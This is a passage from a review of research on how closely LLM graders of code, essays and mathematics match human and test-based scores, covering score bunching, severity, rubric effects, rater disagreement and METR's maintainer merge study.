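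But each label was the expert raters' mean, rounded to a whole level with halves rounded up, and 46.8% of the means on these essays fell exactly halfway. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the average gap was −0.46 levels with halves rounded up, −0.23 without rounding and almost 0 with halves rounded down. So rounding probably explains some of the humans' 36.3%. The LLM graders still did much worse than people on these essays. Quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.50 for one rater compared with the others, but 0.18 for the LLM graders and Jev compared with the labels. Comparing histograms is safer with the raters' individual ratings than with their rounded means.

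### High scores for code that fails its tests

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, tested nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Hidden tests checked whether each completion worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not know which model had written the code, gave up to 5 points for relevance to the surrounding code and up to 5 for helpfulness. These are the results for six of the models:

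| Model | Mean grader score, 0 to 10 | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9.22 | 32.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.13 | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.71 | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.11 | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.07 | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.07 | 40.5% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between grader score and pass rate is about 0.45. The scores bunch in two places. Two models with middling pass rates score close to the maximum, and five models have mean scores within 0.15 points of one another, although their pass rates range from 27.1% to 43.5%.

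Kumarappan and colleagues reply that the grader rated relevance and helpfulness, not correctness, and that a completion can suit its context and still fail a hidden test. They chose these two criteria because they best separated the completions that developers accepted from those they edited or rejected. That is a fair reason not to treat 9.22 as a failed prediction of the pass rate, but it also means that the score should not be read as a measure of whether the code works.

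Mistral's C# results are harder to explain this way. The grader gave its C# completions an average of 9.26, but none of them passed, and their measured similarity to the reference solutions was 0.00. The other eight models had similarities between 0.12 and 0.67 on the same tasks. A similarity of zero across 300 tasks suggests that no usable code reached the tests, perhaps because of a formatting fault. If so, 9.26 is not a sensible score for Mistral's C#, because the grader either read different text from what the tests ran or gave high scores to unusable text.

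To check the grader, three annotators scored 450 completions, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with their averages. The two differed by more than 2 points on 50 completions:

| Direction | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grader too high | 19 | Plausible code with a subtle logical error, such as a wrong boundary or variable |
| Grader too high | 12 | Extra code that nobody had asked for, which the grader rewarded |
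| Grader too low | 13 | Short but accurate documentation, which the grader considered incomplete |
| Grader too low | 6 | Unusual but correct style |

Of the 50 large errors, 31 were scores that were too high and 19 were scores that were too low. A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight if errors in both directions were equally likely. The completions were chosen to cover different score ranges, so the split may not hold for everyday work. It is therefore weak evidence that the grader is lenient in general. The errors are better evidence of a specific weakness, since in 19 of the 50 the grader overlooked faults in code that looked right.

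### One prompt and two kinds of histogram

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of research-level mathematics, better isolates the effect of the grader model. Four models graded the same solutions from 1 to 10, using the same prompt. Each problem had four correct and five incorrect solutions by language models, and one solution by an expert. An accurate grader would therefore give low scores to about half of the solutions.

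GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B spread their scores over most of the scale, while Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B clustered theirs near 10. Each Qwen model scored 53% of the wrong solutions above its own average for the problem. All four models had the same prompt and graded the same sample, so neither can explain the difference.

The bunching of scores at the top of the scale hurt the ranking of solutions less than the histogram suggests. The probability that a correct solution outscored a wrong one, with ties counted as half, was 0.69 for Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.71 for GPT-OSS-120B. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues had each model grade every solution 64 times. Averaging 64 scores can separate a solution that always gets a 10 from one that sometimes gets a 9, whereas the two would often tie if each were graded only once.

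This is the mathematics study from the previous section in which different prompts hardly changed the order of the solutions. Son and colleagues ran that check only on the two GPT-OSS models, so we can't tell from it whether a different prompt would have brought the Qwen scores down from the ceiling.

### Scores that are too low on a balanced set of programs

The most detailed study of code found the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues wanted a set of programs in which every level was about equally common, which is hard to get by collecting code from people or models. Their method, AXIOM, starts with working programs and damages them to order. It uses the 0-to-5 scale from which the first section took its anchored level:

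| Level | Work still needed | Example of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None; at most a different way of writing the same thing |
| 4 | Program works; small local edits for quality | Single-letter variable names |
| 3 | Program works; restructuring for quality | Duplicated code, very long functions |
| 2 | Program is broken; a small local repair | An off-by-one error |
| 1 | Program is broken; a structural repair | A plausible but wrong algorithm |
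| 0 | Rewriting would be quicker | A program for an unrelated task |

A language model applied one or more of 45 rewriting rules to each program. Wang and colleagues kept a rewritten program for levels 3 and 4 only if it still passed its tests, and for levels 1 and 2 only if it failed at least one. An expert then checked the levels and left 73% of them unchanged. The finished set has 1,962 programs in C++, Java and Python. On a 10% sample, Cohen's kappa between human raters was 0.967.

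Wang and colleagues ran three grading methods on two models, using the six levels as the criteria each time. ICE-Score, which the first section introduced, asks for a score directly. CodeJudge has the model list the program's faults first. CodeVisionary is an agent that can run tools, after which several LLM graders discuss the program. These are the results for the 1,632 programs at levels 1 to 5, whose true mean is 2.94:

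| Method and model | Mean score | EMD | Spearman's ρ | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CodeJudge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.71 | 1.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| ICE-Score, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| CodeJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.39 | 1.56 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| CodeVisionary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.74 | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

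All six means are too low, by 0.6 to 1.6 levels. In five of the six rows, the EMD equals the gap between the means to within 0.001 before rounding, so almost all of the mismatch is downward. The exception is ICE-Score with DeepSeek, whose EMD of 0.75 exceeds its gap of 0.59 because the mismatch is upward at some levels.

Simple programs that measure textual similarity to a reference solution had earth mover's distances (EMDs) of only 0.23 to 0.52, but their rank correlations were just 0.11 to 0.15. Their histograms matched the true one fairly well, even though their scores were a poor guide to the true score of any individual graded program.

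The results also depend on how many programs at level 0 the sample contains. Adding the 330 programs at that level raised alpha for ICE-Score with DeepSeek from 0.32 to 0.60 and its rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.65, because a program for an unrelated task is easy to recognize.

The Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC) for the yes/no tasks mentioned in the section on categories show which levels the graders could tell apart:

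| Distinction | Levels it separates | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed or repairable | 0 from the rest | Above 0.75 in most cases |
| Broken or working | 0–2 from 3–5 | 0.35 to 0.40 for ICE-Score |
| Working, and of high quality or not | 5 from 3–4 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Structural or local changes needed | 1 from 2, and 3 from 4 | Below 0.10 |

These graders could make useful judgments at only two of the scale's five boundaries, so some bunching of scores was to be expected. An error about whether a program works also changes the score a lot, since a flawless program misjudged as broken falls from 5 to 2 or lower.

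Compared with ICE-Score, the agent improved the MCC for telling broken programs from working ones by 17% with DeepSeek and 21% with Gemini, and it raised DeepSeek's rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.49. But on programs at levels 1 to 5, alpha fell from 0.32 to 0.20 with DeepSeek and from 0.20 to 0.16 with Gemini. On the full set, alpha rose slightly with Gemini, from 0.47 to 0.48, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that agentic grading always harms absolute agreement does not hold there. The agent was also less stable across five Gemini runs on part of the data, with an alpha between runs of 0.52, compared with 0.87 for ICE-Score.

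Some of this may not be pessimism, for two reasons. First, the human annotator saw the undamaged version of each program, the rules used to damage it and the test results, while the graders had to work most of this out. Second, many of the level-5 programs come from collections of contest problems, where solutions only have to be correct and fast, so a grader may be right to doubt that they are ready for release. But these objections apply mainly to the upper levels, and they probably can't explain gaps of more than a whole level across the set.

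### Favorite levels and widened gaps

Scores can bunch at different levels even when a scale has only three. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). The shares for six of the models are:

| Grader | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mean |
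|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 18% | 18% | 63% | 0.726 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.608 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 51% | 26% | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 42% | 0.511 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32% | 45% | 23% | 0.454 |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 22% | 30% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69% | 4% | 27% | 0.290 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave almost the same mean grade, but GPT-4o mini gave the middle grade to half of the answers and GPT-4o to a sixth. All 18 models gave lower mean grades than the teachers. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest intraclass correlation with the teachers' grades, at 0.470.

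This is mostly severity rather than compression, since 15 of the 18 models had a larger standard deviation than the teachers. The teachers may also have been lenient. Jukiewicz suggests that they took students' intentions and partial understanding into account, and adds that they may have been tired or careless. Most of the models agreed closely with the models' majority grade, but this doesn't show whether they or the teachers were right, because the models could share the same mistake.

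A grader can also exaggerate the differences that a person sees. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied code that a decompiler had reconstructed from machine instructions. Such code is hard to read, with names like `param_1`, and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote it with descriptive names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human volunteer then rated 20 pairs of raw and rewritten functions from 1 to 5:

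| | Human: raw | Human: rewritten | Human: gap | LLM: raw | LLM: rewritten | LLM: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2.05 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structure | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comments | 1.45 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

On overall usefulness, the LLM's gap was 2.8 times the human's, and more than three quarters of the excess came from the LLM scoring the raw code lower than the human did. The LLM's averages lie close to the two ends of the scale, the opposite of compression. Its scores still had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the human's.

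The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering and, when rating four of the pairs a second time, gave the same score in only 25% of cases. It is therefore unknown whether the volunteer or the LLM was closer to an expert's view of the raw code. The direction of the difference between them is more certain, because the LLM's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs.

The clearest measurement of severity comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart, but all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity also changed between the older and newer model in all five same-provider pairs that Sunkavalli compared, by up to 133 points, so what a developer knows about one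 version's scores may not apply to the next.

### Which explanations have been tested

The simplest explanation for scores bunching near the top is that most of the code was good, and this is often reasonable. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly several benchmarks cover their levels, where 1 is perfectly even. Their own set measures 0.997, but an earlier set of 363 programs measures only 0.675. A lopsided histogram may be correct for uneven data. The sample can't be the whole explanation, however, because scores also bunched on the two balanced sets, near the top for the Qwen models in mathematics and too low for code. When a grader sees one item at a time, the other items in the sample can't affect its score, only the histogram and the agreement statistics.

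Vague labels are a plausible cause of differences between graders. The prompt in the programming course did not define the grade "almost correct", and different models gave it to between 4% and 51% of the answers. In Asjad's results, too, the LLM's gap was close to the human's for comments, which are easy to see, and furthest from it for overall usefulness. The closest to a direct test is the security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues, described in the section on categories. Three Claude models differed far more there with a general 1-to-5 scale than with specific checks.

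Yet concrete labels don't guarantee scores at the right level. The AXIOM levels are unusually precise, and the mathematics prompt also described what each band of scores meant. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that aren't in the rubric, such as how good an essay has to be for the top level. They propose testing this with example essays for each level but did not do so.

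If a grader misses faults that appear only when the code runs, its scores can be too high, but not too low. The annotators in *DevBench* identified 19 such cases. If these faults were the main cause of poor calibration, running the code should bring scores closer to the true level, but CodeVisionary did not do this on programs at levels 1 to 5. It found more of the real differences between broken and working programs, but it also lowered the average score with both models, and the averages were already too low. CodeVisionary adds a discussion between graders as well as tools, so its results do not isolate the effect of running the code.

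The explanation from training has the least evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people like. They think it teaches models to be helpful by pointing out defects. But it could just as easily teach models to please people by praising their work, so the explanation doesn't predict whether scores will be low or high. None of these studies graded the same code with a model before and after that stage.

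Some indirect evidence suggests that looking for faults lowers scores. CodeJudge, which lists faults before scoring, averaged 0.65 levels below ICE-Score with DeepSeek and 0.42 below it with Gemini. The two methods also differ in other ways, so listing faults may not explain the whole difference. A developer could easily test this by running the same grader with and without that step.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether more capable grading stops models from scoring more severely than humans. In their main runs, the LLM graders and Jev all scored below the human raters on six of the seven sets with ordered levels. The count was still six when the LLM graders reasoned for longer, when they read the whole rubric at once and when more expensive models from the same companies replaced them. Perplexity's Decider scored below the raters on only four of the seven, and one version of it matched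 the labels on the learner essays about as often as a human rater matched the other raters. Severity is therefore not inevitable, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why the Decider was not severe on those essays.

### Does every grader score too high?

Whether an LLM grader's scores crowd at the top depends on the model. In the mathematics study, only the Qwen models' scores did so, although all the models graded the same solutions with the same prompt. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that other factors matter too. When rating completions for relevance and helpfulness, it gave two models more than 9 out of 10. With the AXIOM levels, its average was 1.1 to 1.6 levels too low, and in the programming course it failed 46% of the answers, while teachers failed 18%. These three studies used different code and different prompts, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the rubric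 from that of the sample.

For code, the evidence that graders are too harsh is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they are too lenient, because the AXIOM and course-grading studies compare thousands of scores with human labels, while the high scores in *DevBench* measure something its tests do not. A few more studies could change that balance. To find out where a particular grader's scores bunch, a developer needs to compare them with expert scores on a sample of the code it will grade, and to repeat the comparison when the model or the rubric changes.

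## How closely graders match expert scores on code

Four studies compare LLM graders with human raters or test results in enough detail to show which kinds of software work the graders can judge. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the AXIOM team), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had graders score translated code, newly written code and code summaries. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested graders' correctness verdicts and summary ratings. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, used LLMs to grade student programs, and Van Mullem and colleagues used them to score answers to students' questions.

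| Study | Items and scale | Reference | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | 150 translated programs, 1 to 5 | Mean of two raters who knew the languages | GPT-4o | r = 0.79 |
| | 150 generated functions, 1 to 5 | Same raters | GPT-4o | r = 0.57 |
| | 150 code summaries, 1 to 5 | Same raters | GPT-4o | r = 0.23 |
| Crupi and colleagues | 2,686 functions, right or wrong | Tests | GPT-4-turbo | κ = 0.21 (Java), 0.10 (Python) |
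| | 1,163 code summaries, 1 to 5 on three criteria | Median of three raters, from a pool of nine with master's degrees in computing | GPT-4-turbo | α = 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Pathak and colleagues | 80 Java exam answers, 0 to 35 | Consensus of two final-year students | GPT-4o mini | r = 0.91 |
| | 150 algorithm exercises, marked step by step | Same kind of consensus | Several models combined | r = 0.83 |
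| Van Mullem and colleagues | 100 answers to programming students, 0 to 5 | One expert | LLM with the expert's own answer | weighted κ = 0.655, r = 0.82 |

Newer models have replaced every grader in the first three studies, so the results are outdated as measures of what graders can do. They are still useful for seeing what made grading easier or harder.

### Judging whether code works

Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the description of a function and one implementation, with no correct version for comparison. In Java, it accepted 72% of the functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% and 35%, respectively. A grader that ignored the code would accept the same share of both groups, so gaps of 22 and 11 percentage points show only a weak ability to tell passing functions from failing ones. Weak tests are unlikely to explain this, because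 the researchers had already removed 27 problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

GPT-4-turbo did better on planted bugs. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct Java and Python functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each function, they made one copy with a bug and one that looked different but behaved the same. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies in each language, but it also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python. The planted bugs may have been easier to see than the mistakes models make, since a tool inserted them using simple text patterns. The sample also excluded correct functions that either model had wrongly rejected.

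GPT-4-turbo was apparently harsher on code written by people. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct. Crupi and colleagues measure bias as the average verdict minus the average test result, which gives −0.47 for human code and between 0.19 and 0.41 for code from the eight models. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a grader can't overrate functions that are all correct. A fairer comparison includes only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, including the human-written ones, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct model-written ones. Some of the remaining difference may come from difficulty, since the problems that models solve are probably easier.

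Graders seem to match expert scores more closely when they have a working program to compare with. In the translation task of Wang, Guo and colleagues, the grader receives the original program, which shows exactly what the translation should do. In the generation task, it receives only a description, a signature and notes on the other functions that the code may call. GPT-4o's correlation with the human raters was 0.79 for translation and 0.57 for generation. The tasks differ in other ways too, and the two human raters also agreed less with each other on generation (0.80) than on translation (0.86).

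The human raters also had a reference answer, which the LLM graders did not. Simple metrics that count the text shared with that answer reached 0.66 on generated code, about as good as the best LLM grader (DeepSeek-V2.5, 0.69). On translations, no such metric exceeded 0.34, because two correct translations can look quite different. Text-matching metrics therefore work best when there are few reasonable ways to write the code.

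A grader can give a score close to the human one and still miss a fault. In one example, a C program used a fixed seed to generate random numbers from 0 to 999,999. The Python translation called a library function without setting the seed and also allowed 1,000,000. GPT-4o gave the translation a 3, close to the human average of 3.25. It correctly objected to the change of method but missed the extra value.

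People and the best graders also had similar score distributions, with scores most common between 0.6 and 0.8 when converted to a 0-to-1 scale. But Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, had a similar peak for translation and generation even though its correlations with the raters were only 0.39 and 0.40.

More elaborate ways of using GPT-4o helped little. Averaging 20 scores, or grading the answers in batches over several rounds, raised the correlation with expert scores by at most 0.06 on any of the three tasks.

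### Two opposite results on code summaries

For summaries, Wang, Guo and colleagues found almost no useful agreement between LLM graders and human raters. The best LLM grader's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.47 for a metric based on text shared with the reference summary. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.74, so human disagreement can't explain the LLM grader's low correlation.

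Crupi and colleagues found much better agreement on whether a summary covers what the code does. Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4-turbo's scores and the median human rating was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python.

The likely reason is that the two studies used different scoring criteria. Wang, Guo and colleagues used one overall score and expected a short description of the function's purpose, but many of the summaries explained the code step by step. GPT-4o gave one of these a perfect 5 and praised its completeness, while the human average was 2.75. Crupi and colleagues rated content separately from conciseness, so a long summary could get full marks for content. Their grader did worse on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.40 for Java and 0.36 for Python. Together, the studies suggest that these older models were better at checking whether information was present than at recognizing when there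 was too much of it.

Agreement on style was lower in Java than in Python, with alphas of 0.29 and 0.44 for "fluency and understandability". This criterion combined grammar with how much specialist knowledge a reader needs, so graders and raters may have weighed different things.

Giving the grader the raters' own instructions, which described what each score meant, didn't help. With a simple prompt, the instructions lowered GPT-4-turbo's alpha on all three criteria in both languages. The largest drop was for the conciseness of Python summaries, from 0.36 to 0.03. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the instructions raised some values and lowered others. Detailed level descriptions are therefore worth testing before use, even when people have applied them successfully.

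### Student programs and question-specific rubrics

Pathak and colleagues tested a different kind of instruction, a rubric written for one programming question. The rubric for a method that reads players from a file, for example, gives one mark each for steps such as opening the file and skipping the header line. A general rubric has criteria, such as correctness, that could apply to any program.

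They also propose a measure of how strict a grader is. With gᵢ for the grader's mark on program i, eᵢ for the human mark, R for the maximum mark and N for the number of programs:

leniency = [(g₁ − e₁) + … + (g_N − e_N)] / (N × R)

This measure is the average of the grader's score minus the human score, divided by the length of the scale. It reaches 1 only if the grader gives full marks to programs that all deserve zero. Pathak and colleagues suggest aiming for a value between −0.1 and 0.1, which on the 35-mark exam means that the grader's average is within 3.5 marks of the human average.

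The same method of combining several models gave these results with each kind of rubric:

| | General rubric | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Exam: Pearson's r | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| Exam: leniency | −0.071 | −0.067 |
| Algorithm exercises: Pearson's r | 0.562 | 0.825 |
| Algorithm exercises: leniency | −0.098 | 0.005 |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that question-specific rubrics are clearly better, but their results support this only for the algorithm exercises. On the exam, this grader did equally well with either kind of rubric. The specific rubric probably added little there because the exam already gave step-by-step instructions for each method. The algorithm exercises allow several approaches, and their rubrics list the marks for each one.

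The human graders also used the question-specific rubrics, so some of the gain on the exercises may come from telling the LLM which criteria the humans applied, rather than from a better understanding of the code. The rubrics are still useful to a teacher who wants marks that follow the course's scheme.

Marks can change a lot depending on whether the grader receives the whole rubric at once or one point at a time. When GPT-4o mini applied the whole exam rubric at once, its leniency was 0.082, or 2.9 marks too high. When it received one point at a time, its leniency was −0.329, or 11.5 marks too low. Pearson's r fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.38. Pathak and colleagues observed that a grader with only one point to consider tends to award nothing unless the code meets it completely. Comparing the totals with human marks would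 show whether dividing a rubric into separate calls has made a grader too strict.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no leniency on the exam (−0.008) when it applied the whole rubric at once, but its correlation with the human marks (0.84) was lower than GPT-4o mini's.

Before computing kappa, Pathak and colleagues sorted the human marks and the LLM marks separately into five groups by rank. If the LLM gave everyone five extra marks, the kappa would therefore stay the same. GPT-4o mini's kappa of 0.60 on the exam measures agreement on relative position, so it isn't comparable with a kappa computed on the marks themselves.

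Van Mullem and colleagues gave their grader even more help by including an expert's answer to the same student question. The grader listed the teaching points in the expert's answer, noted which ones the answer being graded lacked and which points it added, and then gave a score. It matched the expert's score exactly on 55% of the answers, but comparing two explanations is easier than finding an unknown bug in a program.

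All 100 answers in that test came from language models, so it doesn't show whether the grader scores teachers' answers as accurately. Van Mullem and colleagues then used the grader to compare models with the course's own teachers. The teachers averaged 2.93 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34. The grader might take points off a teacher's short but sufficient reply for omitting something in the reference answer.

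Most of the high correlations come from studies of student work, but student work isn't necessarily easier to grade than professional code. In Jukiewicz's programming course, described in the previous section, the best of 18 models had an intraclass correlation of only 0.47 with the teachers, and the prompt left "almost correct" undefined. In the studies with better results, graders had a detailed rubric or a reference answer. Having one of these may matter more than who wrote the code, though none of the studies varied the two factors separately.

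### How a correlation of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.3 can both be right

Van Mullem and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82, while Crupi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.29 for the fluency of Java summaries. These numbers don't show that the grader in Van Mullem's study was more accurate, because a severity shift lowers alpha but not correlation, and the range of quality in the sample affects both.

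Suppose a grader scores two invented sets of ten programs and makes the same errors on each. Two scores are one level too high, one is one level too low, and seven are exactly right:

| | Varied programs | Mostly good programs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Grader | 2, 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% |
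| Mean absolute error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pearson's r | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.92 | 0.37 |

A one-level grading error hardly affects the ranking of programs that deserve scores from 1 to 5, but it can reverse the order of a good program and a very good one when every program deserves a 4 or a 5.

Something similar probably happened with the Java summaries. On average, GPT-4-turbo scored both content and fluency about 0.3 levels above the raters, yet alpha was 0.58 for content and 0.29 for fluency. The raters' average content scores for the six sources of summaries (five models and the original developers) ranged from 2.88 to 4.68. For fluency, five of the six averages were 4.40 or higher, so there was much less difference for the grader to detect.

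Pathak and colleagues, by contrast, chose 80 of 350 exam answers, 20 from each of four mark ranges. This represents weak and strong answers equally, but it probably also makes the correlation higher than it would be in a class where most students do well.

Averaging can raise agreement further. GPT-4-turbo's average content scores ranked the six sources of Java summaries in the same order as the raters' did, except that the bottom two were swapped. Its errors on single summaries partly canceled out in the averages. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about whole code repositories, likewise reports a correlation of 0.972 between the combined scores of an LLM panel and those of three human experts. The paper gives correlations for individual answers separately, so this figure probably describes averages. It supports using the panel to compare systems, but it is little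 help in judging how far to trust the score of one answer.

### Newer models and larger changes

Replacing an old grader with a current one doesn't reliably bring scores closer to human ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on Crupi's summaries and two other datasets, covering commit messages and code readability. Each new model beat the best grader from the original studies in at most four of nine comparisons. The test somewhat favored the old graders, because the original researchers had picked them as the best on the same data and the new models had to use the old prompts.

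Good results also don't always carry over to other tasks. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) describes SWE-Judge, which combines several grading strategies. On code generation and program repair, SWE-Judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. In the 2026 rerun, a version of SWE-Judge based on GPT-5.4-mini had an alpha of 0.57 for the content of Python summaries and −0.24 for their conciseness.

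Some of the highest agreement for newer models is on comments that automated reviewers leave on proposed code changes. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated such comments from 1 to 10. On a sample of 200, its alpha with human annotators was 0.94 for relevance, 0.95 for conciseness and 0.87 for clarity. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 review comments and still found unweighted kappas of 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity.

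These values are very high for a ten-point scale. Crupi's raters, who used only five levels, had alphas between 0.56 and 0.81 with one another. Review comments are short and may be easier to rate than summaries of long functions. But the annotators in both studies also co-wrote the papers, so the tests are worth repeating with outside reviewers.

Agreement was lower when graders assessed the code itself. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) evaluates patches that a model has revised during code review. It uses 18 LLM graders, each counting one kind of problem. Their counts correlated at 0.395 to 0.684 with the average of two researchers' counts. A grader at the lower end could easily rank two patches with similar numbers of problems in the wrong order.

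For changes that affect a whole repository, the closest evidence uses yes/no judgments rather than ordinal scores. In SWE Atlas, described earlier, graders agreed well with human verdicts on separate checklist items. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects and either accepted each change or requested revisions. A direct test would have maintainers and a current LLM score the same changes on the same ordinal scale. Until researchers publish one, developers who want to use ordinal scores on large changes will have to run a smaller version themselves.

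## How much experts disagree, and what that does to the comparison

A grader may agree poorly with human reviewers partly because reviewers disagree with each other and don't always give the same code the same score twice. To interpret a grader's agreement with reviewers, we need to know how well another reviewer would agree with them.

### Twenty-eight people and one rubric

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, paid 28 students at King's College London to grade first-year Java projects. All were third-year, master's or PhD students, as teaching assistants usually are, and 21 had never graded before. They worked in seven groups of four. Every member of a group graded the same 40 projects, which were simulations of predators and prey, with the course's own rubric and 14 letter grades from F to A++. These are the averages:

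| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Change on regrading, in grade steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 |
| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 |

Even the most consistent group reached an alpha of only 0.45 for correctness. The AC2 values are higher, but AC2 tends to be high when grades are lopsided, and only about 10% of the projects got less than a B−.

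The last column comes from one project in each group's first batch of 20 that reappeared, unannounced, in the second. Of the 22 people who didn't notice, only one gave the same four grades again, although 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently. One repeat per person is little evidence about any individual, but the average change is hard to dismiss.

Some disagreements had clear causes. One project completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Its grades for correctness were D, C−, B+ and A+, because two graders penalized the windows heavily and two gave more weight to the finished tasks. Another project got F, F, A and A+. While removing students' names, the researchers had accidentally added extra files that stopped the code from compiling, and apparently not every grader deleted them as instructed.

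These alphas are probably near the low end of what to expect, because the graders were mostly beginners, the rubric was general and the assignment was open-ended. The experienced raters in the study by Crupi and colleagues agreed much better on code summaries. Messer and colleagues conclude that a "gold standard" of human grading may not exist, but they don't accept that as a reason to tolerate equally inconsistent automated graders.

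### What maintainers merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the maintainer review mentioned at the end of the previous section. Five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) for the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The four maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from models.

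The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR uses this figure to adjust for noise in their decisions:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The share of AI patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. The adjustment reduced this gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). The two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

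The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. Some rejections may have been justified, for example because a project's standards had risen since the original merge. The 68% is also based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range alone would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is very likely real, but its size is less certain than the published figure suggests.

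The 68% figure does not measure how well two maintainers agree. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, and the projects had merged all 47 human patches, so a reviewer who accepted 68% of patches at random would have produced the same figure.

A merge decision and a quality score both reflect whether the code works and how well it is written, but the merge decision also depends on how good the reviewer requires a patch to be. METR asked the maintainers to rate each patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them were rated at least 80%, so many of the rejected ones were close to acceptable. When METR counted 80% progress as a pass, the unadjusted gap between the test and maintainer pass rates fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

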